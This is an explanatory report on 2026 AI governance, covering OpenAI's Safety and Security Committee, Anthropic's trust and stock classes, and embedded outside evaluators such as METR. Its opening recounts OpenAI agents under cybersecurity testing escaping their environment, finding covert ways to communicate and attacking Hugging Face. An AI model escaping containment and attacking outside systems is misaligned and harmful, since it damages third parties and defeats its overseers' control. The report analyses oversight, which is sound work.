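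The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The agents soon found another way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

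The staff who handled the June alert had enough information to be worried and apparently could have recommended a halt, but it is unclear why they didn't. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's August technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. They may have misjudged the danger, as people on call often do when an alert looks like many earlier ones. The executives' earlier emails suggest that pressure to release models on schedule also played a part, although the evidence that the executives added no safeguards comes from anonymous employees.

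After the incident, an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and with oversight from the SSC. Not For Private Gain did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. By September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of its safety measures, according to a TechCrunch report carried by InternetUA (2026).

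If nobody told the committee before the attack, it had no chance to use its powers, and the fault lies in how OpenAI reports incidents to it. If somebody did, the committee either let the tests continue or failed to stop them, which would be more serious. The first problem is easier to fix. OpenAI could require staff to report any escape from a test environment to the committee within a day, and the committee could then decide whether testing should resume.

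It also matters whether employees feel safe bringing bad news to directors. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three former employees published a letter about their dismissal. The dismissed safety staff had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a committee of part-time directors depends on such staff to tell it what is going wrong.

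The Foundation may have to answer for the incident in court, because the California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names it as a defendant alongside the company.

### Overlapping boards and missing staff

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the structure in September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's strongest power is to remove the company's directors, but most of its own directors would have to vote against themselves to use it. The group had warned in 2025 that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's special shares would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

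Several directors also do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports the July appointments of the two newest members of both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Both of their companies are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide whether a business relationship compromises a director's independence.

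OpenAI says the Foundation and the company share directors to avoid "fragmented governance" and to help the mission and the business advance together. Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties. Overlap has some merit, because the directors who fired Altman in 2023 knew too little about the company, and directors who regularly attend its board meetings should know more. But Kolter gets the same information as a non-voting observer, without a director's duties to the company, so the Foundation could inform its directors without putting them on both boards.

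The overlap is less of a problem for a decision to halt a model, because the SSC can make that decision without a vote of the full Foundation board.

A bigger practical problem is that the SSC has no known staff of its own. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grants and general operations, and by September it had not appointed a chief executive. The SSC can presumably question the company's safety staff, but they work for Altman.

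The Foundation could solve this problem itself. Under the memorandum, the company must lend it staff and other resources for free, and if they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation can also afford to hire its own experts. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) cites the *New York Times*' estimate of its wealth, and a dozen engineers who reported only to Kolter would cost a tiny fraction of that.

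Not For Private Gain, which criticized the restructuring, still called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. It also said the attorneys general might oversee OpenAI more actively because they now have specific promises to enforce. Members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter.

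### The deadlines of October 2026

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to add a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Christiano also joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment answered one criticism that Not For Private Gain made that month.

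California's memorandum requires a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board. Delaware required only that at least two Foundation directors not serve on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, accepts that Christiano's appointment met California's requirement but calls it the bare minimum. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

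*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make this risk acceptable, but believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly. The statement describes the appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and says outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." The SSC's record so far is hard to judge by that standard because it consists of two formal delays that outsiders cannot examine.

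The second obligation was a public report on the company's progress toward its mission. The memorandum requires one at least once a year but sets no date. Not For Private Gain interpreted this to mean the first was due soon after the restructuring's first anniversary in late October. OpenAI had not published it by September, and it is unclear whether it has since. The group wanted the report to explain when the SSC had used its authority, what resources it had, and how staff had informed it of safety incidents.

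### What a stock market listing would change

*42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

Selling shares to the public would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors. The company would need the Foundation's approval to weaken that right, and California would get 21 days' notice. But investors or their bankers might ask for changes before the sale, and most of the people who would decide for the Foundation are also directors of the company raising the money. The SSC's approval right may be more vulnerable because it rests on a contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both rights will survive a sale.

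A stock market listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue over the directors' duty to balance interests, because the minimum holding needed to sue would fall from 2 percent of the company to shares worth $2 million. Shareholders could allege that the directors had neglected the public, but they would more likely allege that the directors had neglected profit. If they sued over a model held back for safety, the directors could rely on the charter's mission-only rule. That defense would give directors a strong reason to classify such a decision as a safety issue and record why they made it.

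If OpenAI were publicly traded and the SSC held back an important model, the company's share price could fall the same day, reducing many employees' savings and the value of the Foundation's own endowment.

Outsiders might learn more about the powers of the Safety and Security Committee if OpenAI lists its shares in the United States. A company that does so normally has to file its charter and its most important contracts with the securities regulator. If the agreement between OpenAI and the Foundation counts as one of those contracts, investors and the public could read what the committee is entitled to approve.

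## Can a startup bind itself to a mission as it grows?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They had no nonprofit parent to hold them to a mission, so they wrote restraints into the company's stock. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can now elect four of its seven directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its seven co-founders a narrow majority of the remaining votes. These arrangements protect the company very well from its public shareholders, but they protect the trustees much less well from the founders and staff.

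### The trust in 2023

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic in September 2023, gives externalities as the reason for the trust. Unlike customers, workers and suppliers, the general public has no contract with an AI developer and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh those risks, but they answer only to stockholders. The company therefore created a new kind of stockholder with a duty to consider the public as well as investors' returns.

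Anthropic expected the trustees to consider extreme, long-range questions and not to intervene in ordinary business. They might ask, for example, whether the company's leaders had enough reason to test a model for catastrophic risks when a rival might launch first. Anthropic argued that safety and profit support each other in most decisions, because safety research requires frontier models and revenue pays for them. Tan's model of the race suggests that founders who trust their rivals less than themselves will find that argument convincing whether or not it is true, so it makes sense to have people without shares check it.

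*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the trust's legal design, on which the three advised Anthropic as outside lawyers. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which trustees run for a stated purpose instead of for named beneficiaries. Its purpose copies the duty of Anthropic's directors to balance the mission, investors' returns and the interests of people the company affects. The trustees may therefore favor investors if they think the balance calls for it, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore investors on questions of safety.

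Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the think tank RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US. Trustees serve one-year terms, and those in office elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need, but the company can withhold it to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid clearly excessive expense.

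Shah, who chairs the trust, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving in October 2026. Lichtenberg lists three others: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That fits the trustees' careers. Christiano, the one technical safety researcher among the first five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The current trustees may still suit the job, since choosing directors takes judgment about people more than technical knowledge. Kevin Frazier, the law and AI specialist, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

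The trust's power over Anthropic's board grew in stages, beginning with the right to elect one of five directors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found that Anthropic's charter gave the trust a second seat in May 2026 or once the company had raised $5 billion, and a third in May 2027 or at $6 billion, whichever came sooner in each case. Anthropic raised both amounts well before those dates. It later enlarged the board to seven and gave the trust four seats. Large fundraising rounds thus brought forward the trust's majority, although they might be expected to weaken a startup's safety commitments.

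### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The offer price was $83, and the shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News called a record (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

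Buyers of these shares got very little say over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes |
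| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The general vote covers nearly everything shareholders decide apart from the trust's own board seats. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1 percent.

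This separates the founders' votes from their wealth almost completely. Each of the seven owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders together therefore own about 10 percent of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which will leave the group with about 2 percent of the company but still a majority of the general vote. A founder who has given away most of a fortune has less money to gain from hurrying, but no less power to gain, and may be no less convinced that Anthropic should be first.

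Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can vote the shares of two charities in addition to his own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the two proxies that give him this power among the contracts filed with the prospectus. The charities cannot revoke the proxies.

In its filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic justifies the founders' share by saying that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." This may be true of these seven people, but nearly every founder with super-voting shares tells investors the same thing. The trust exists because Anthropic thought in 2023 that good intentions needed a check.

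### A board of seven

The trust and the founders between them can fill every seat on the board.

| Seats | Who elects the directors | Who can remove them without cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three trust seats | The trust | The trust |
| One "designated" trust seat | The trust, but the board's nominating committee can put the choice to an employee vote | The trust, subject to the same employee vote |
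| Three general seats | Shareholders, with the founders' share deciding | Shareholders, with the founders' share deciding |

凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology site TechCrunch, mentions the employee vote. This vote gives the founders and staff a way to defeat the trust, even though the trust has four seats.

Suppose the trustees want a new chief executive and the three general directors do not. Removing the chief executive takes four of the board's seven votes, so all four of the trust's directors must agree. If the designated director, one of those four, sides with the chief executive, the trustees can try to replace that director. The nominating committee can then refuse and ask the employees. According to KSL, one member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. If the employees back management,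 the designated director stays and the chief executive keeps the job by four votes to three.

Mowshowitz probably means something like this when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is true of a dispute over that one seat. But the founders and employees can only reject a candidate or protect a sitting director, not install someone the trust did not choose. The trust also keeps three seats whatever the employees think.

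Anthropic gives its staff a formal vote on a single director. This looks like a lesson from OpenAI, where staff had no formal say but defeated the board in 2023 after nearly all of them threatened to resign. A vote should be less destructive than such a threat. But it is also a check on the trustees, and employees who own shares have a financial interest in the choice, of a kind that trustees are not allowed to have. Employees lose their Class E voting stock if they join a competitor, according to Rijo.

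An empty seat has weakened the trust further. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in late October. The six remaining directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

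Accounts differ on which of these people the trust chose. Fried and Reiter, describing the board in April, count Daniela Amodei among the trust's directors and Liddell among those that common stockholders elected. In October, loops (2026) had them the other way round in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, after working out Liddell's seat by elimination. In both accounts, the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, which is not a majority. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept that rule when it listed, Dario Amodei would settle a three-to-three split over a risky model. The trustees could fix this by filling the vacant seat, and it is hard to see why they took more than five months.

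The founders can direct their share's votes only when a majority of the continuing founders agree, which takes four if all seven remain. Otherwise, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of Class A votes favored a candidate, 60 percent of the founders' block would too, and the candidate would win with 60 percent overall. Public shareholders therefore have real influence over three seats when the founders cannot reach a majority.

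The special share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders can still use it. If only three were left, two of them would form a majority, so two people, possibly the Amodei siblings if both remained, could control 50.1 percent of the general vote.

After the share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the three general directors, and the trust will keep its four seats. The board will also split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Companies once widely used staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win elections in more than one year to replace most of a board. At Anthropic, a buyer who won every shareholder election would still fill only three of the seven seats. Once enough founders leave, the trustees would face no rival with a comparable block of votes,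 though Mowshowitz overstates what trustees do when he concludes that the trust will then run Anthropic.

Adding board seats would not help anyone trying to get around the trust. Fried and Reiter found that the charter they examined required the trust's consent to change the size of the board, unless the trust got at least half of any new seats. Expanding the board from seven directors to nine without that consent would therefore leave the trust with at least five seats.

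### Who can change or end the trust

In 2023 there were three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the company's stockholders. Until the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, they could agree on it with the directors instead. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called this last power a failsafe, because the trust was an experiment and the company wanted a way out if it failed. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats, because by then Anthropic would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. But the company did not say how large the supermajority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, pointed out that nobody could judge the failsafe without that figure, and that a few big investors such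 as Amazon and Google might own enough stock to use the failsafe.

That worry has eased, since Amazon and Google now hold non-voting stock and Amazon's contract caps its stake at 12 percent. As of early October 2026, the charter also gave shareholders no direct way to override the trust. According to loops, converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. Any power to dissolve the trust against its will therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which Anthropic kept private until it filed it with its prospectus on October 26.

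Published accounts still differ on who can amend or dissolve the trust. Fried and Reiter, writing in May, say that an unspecified supermajority of investors holds this power. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties must agree. Mowshowitz's remark about founders and employees seems to concern choosing a director rather than dissolving the trust. It is unclear from these accounts whether the shareholders' failsafe survived the listing and how many votes would be needed to use it.

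Which shares count may matter more than the percentage. If the failsafe uses the general vote, the founders can always block it, because public shareholders have at most 49.9 percent. In that case, the listing made an investor protection usable only with the founders' help. If the count excludes the founders' special share, the founders can vote only their Class A stock, and a determined group of outside investors might reach the threshold.

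Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that under the agreement, shareholders who want a court to enforce the trust must hold at least 10 percent of the voting power, not counting the special share. They must have held it for a year and must keep it until the case ends. At the first day's closing price, 1 percent of Anthropic was worth about $16 billion. If a quarter of the stock were non-voting, a tenth of the voting shares would cost more than $120 billion. An investor who first bought at the listing could not sue before November 2027.

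The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can also enforce the agreement. The main legal risk to a neglectful trustee therefore comes from the other trustees and the managers the trust is supposed to check. This threshold applies only to suits over the trust. Shareholders who think the directors have failed to balance the PBC's three interests need only $2 million of stock to sue, although the legal standard is very lenient toward directors.

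Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's stock disappears or passes to someone with no commitment to the mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But those provisions let the directors decide how to balance profit against public benefit, and someone other than the trust would then be choosing the directors.

### The trustees and model releases

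Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, helps oversee this work. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, management compiles its assessment in a Risk Report. Sharma notes that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment and resulting plans are adequate.

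The trust has a direct say in one situation. Both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the danger other developers already create. Google's framework lets Google's own reviewers weigh a similar argument about rivals. Having someone outside management examine this argument is sensible, since every developer in a race finds it tempting. The weak point is the word "heavily," because managers who wanted to avoid the trustees could base their case on something else.

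For other releases, trustees can advise the company and choose its directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over strategy and daily management. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Fried and Reiter found that the charter gives the trust weaker powers, mainly a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions. That notice is useful if the directors elected by the trust are willing to vote against the transaction, but it leaves very little time to replace them if they are not.

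OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release without removing anyone. Outsiders learned from its chair's court testimony that the committee has asked for two delays. An objection from one of Anthropic's trustees would normally stay inside the company, so it is hard to tell whether the trustees have ever influenced a release. Anthropic could settle the question fairly easily by announcing each time the trust approves or rejects a Risk Report.

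### Whether trustees do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter, who work at Harvard, argue that bodies like the LTBT may do too much. They accept that these bodies could also give in to financial pressure, which is the usual complaint. They call the trustees "self-appointed mission guardians," who can override investors and choose their own successors. No one can pay the trustees for results, because nobody can measure benefit to humanity the way they measure profit, and outsiders can't easily dismiss them.

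Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board with the power to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their differences privately for about two decades. In July 2021, the board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli distributor's license because it considered sales there inconsistent with that mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, other customers began boycotts, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever enabled the distributor to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. The directors had hurt investors and caused the sales they wanted to end to become permanent. Fried and Reiter call the danger of such an outcome "Ben & Jerry's risk."

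They count OpenAI's attempt to fire Sam Altman as the second case. The attempt nearly destroyed the company, and many of the most safety-minded researchers later left. But the outside investigation found that the directors had acted over a loss of trust, not over product safety. The case shows that directors whom investors cannot remove may handle a crisis badly, but it is doubtful evidence about what happens when guardians pursue a mission too zealously. That leaves one clear failure, at a company whose guardians had worked tolerably for twenty years. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

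Foundations and trusts control many successful companies, including the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter set these aside because their controllers need profits to fund a school or medical research, so they want much the same thing as other shareholders. A body that may have to hold back a profitable AI model has a conflict with investors that Hershey's trustees don't face.

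Among the companies they discuss, Fried and Reiter worry least about guardians doing too much at Anthropic. They mainly credit the shareholders' failsafe, which they call a kill switch, but acknowledge that it also makes the trustees less able to protect the public. The founders' share, which came after their paper, also restrains reckless trustees. For safety, then, the greater danger at Anthropic is that the trustees will do too little. In February 2026 the company relaxed a promise to pause work on dangerous models, so that it would no longer pause if a rival had released a comparable or better one. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition, which no arrangement of trustees at one company can remove.

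Roberto Tallarita, who also teaches law at Harvard, argued in 2023, after the crisis at OpenAI, that because AI companies need so much cash, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" (quoted by Fried and Reiter). Anthropic now looks less exposed to this problem than it did. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. Its investors could not force a change by refusing to fund the next round. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it needs revenue to keep growing, and managers feel that pressure through their budgets whoever elects the board.

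Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more positive about what the legal form can do. In an Associated Press article published by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), he gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum could hardly refuse, because the price was far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the premium. Anthropic doesn't need this advantage now, because no one can buy control while the founders' share exists. The legal form will matter more when that share is gone and a bidder offers shareholders a very high price.

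In the listing, investors bought $81.3 billion of stock that cannot outvote the founders, and they pushed the price up on the first day. Fried and Reiter had predicted that few companies would copy arrangements that investors could not undo, but the buyers of Anthropic's stock evidently did not demand much protection. They may respect the mission, or they may doubt that the trustees will ever cost them money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

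### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic has made it hard for any one group to abandon its benefit-corporation status. To drop that status, a Delaware company must amend its charter, which takes a proposal from the directors and then a majority of the shareholders' votes. The trust elects most of Anthropic's directors when its seats are full, and the founders hold most of the votes, so each can normally stop the other from dropping it.

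Elon Musk's company xAI had dropped its status as a benefit corporation by May 2024. Musk had begun suing OpenAI that year, accusing it of abandoning its founding purpose. The public generally learned of xAI's change only in August 2025, when journalists reported it.

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid the conflict by having nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they announced that their first product would be a safe superintelligence. A company with no customers has no launch dates to meet or quarterly sales to protect. Investors had still put in about $3 billion by April 2025, at a valuation that reached $32 billion.

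The plan removed commercial deadlines but not the need for capital and staff. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired Gross, then the company's chief executive. That November, Sutskever said in an interview that the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because the world would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. This is a reasonable argument, and OpenAI had long made a similar one for releasing its models in stages. Sutskever could change the plan because it was a founder's strategy that no trust or foundation could enforce.

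## What can nonprofits do without building frontier models?

Even Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, needed billions of dollars from investors, and nonprofits can't sell shares to raise money. So several nonprofits instead publish models for research, look for safer designs, campaign, and assess the models that companies build. Some have done these assessments inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

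### Research and campaigning on donated money

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, is among the best-funded charities that train language models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models over five years, or about $30 million a year. Anthropic's recent computing agreements, worth up to $517 billion by an estimate that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, come to about $52 billion a year if spread over ten years, roughly 1,700 times as much. The grant isn't Ai2's whole budget, and Anthropic uses much of its computing power to serve customers. But even if only a tenth of that power went to training, Anthropic's yearly spending on it would be about 170 times the yearly grant.

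Ai2 publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models along with the weights, while most companies that release open models publish only the weights. Outsiders can search the training data for the documents behind something OLMo writes, which they can't do with Claude or Gemini. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and became a nonprofit in 2023, with donations from AI companies and others. For its Pythia project, it trained 16 models on public data and saved 154 copies of each during training, so that researchers could study how abilities develop. But some dangers, such as agents breaking out of a test network, may appear only in models far more capable than these.

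LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, is developing "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. Developers could use the system as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm before an AI agent acts and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Bengio has said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it checks, so LawZero may eventually need frontier-scale computing. It would also need developers to install the guardrail.

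The Future of Life Institute, an American charity, runs campaigns and grades AI developers on safety. Its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who in 2021 donated coins that brought in about $665 million. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

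### The terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers have usually seen a model shortly before its release, too late to learn much about how the company trained it. But for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, funded mainly by donations, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A startup, two large technology firms and a company under a nonprofit all accepted the same kind of inspection.

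In September, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic. Sam Altman promised similar access to OpenAI. Outside evaluators with this kind of access are called embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have desks and company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access.

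OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as participants. METR and Transluce are nonprofits. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

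The table compares Anthropic's terms with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people, with continuing access promised | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
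| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; pre-approved employees | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Two reports, with nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |
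| Redactions | Anthropic decides, within preset categories | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators can tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. METR will also assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

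OpenAI's version of embedded evaluation is narrower than what Altman promised, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees can tell an evaluator about problems that nobody outside would think to ask about. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

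The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, and Transluce could not publicly report a similar danger if it found one in an unreleased OpenAI model. But Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, so the committee will have a source of information besides management.

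### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest example of what a nonprofit can learn from access inside a company. It examines how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors, which matters because faster development leaves everyone less time to check each model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks from August 12. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

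METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

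The unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. That pattern no longer fits once the internal models are included.

METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than Anthropic's private analysis.

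Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR had made it harder for Anthropic to delay saying this, though Anthropic might have said it anyway.

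Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a serious argument, because publishing them could speed up the race. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider cannot tell which concern decided a particular case.

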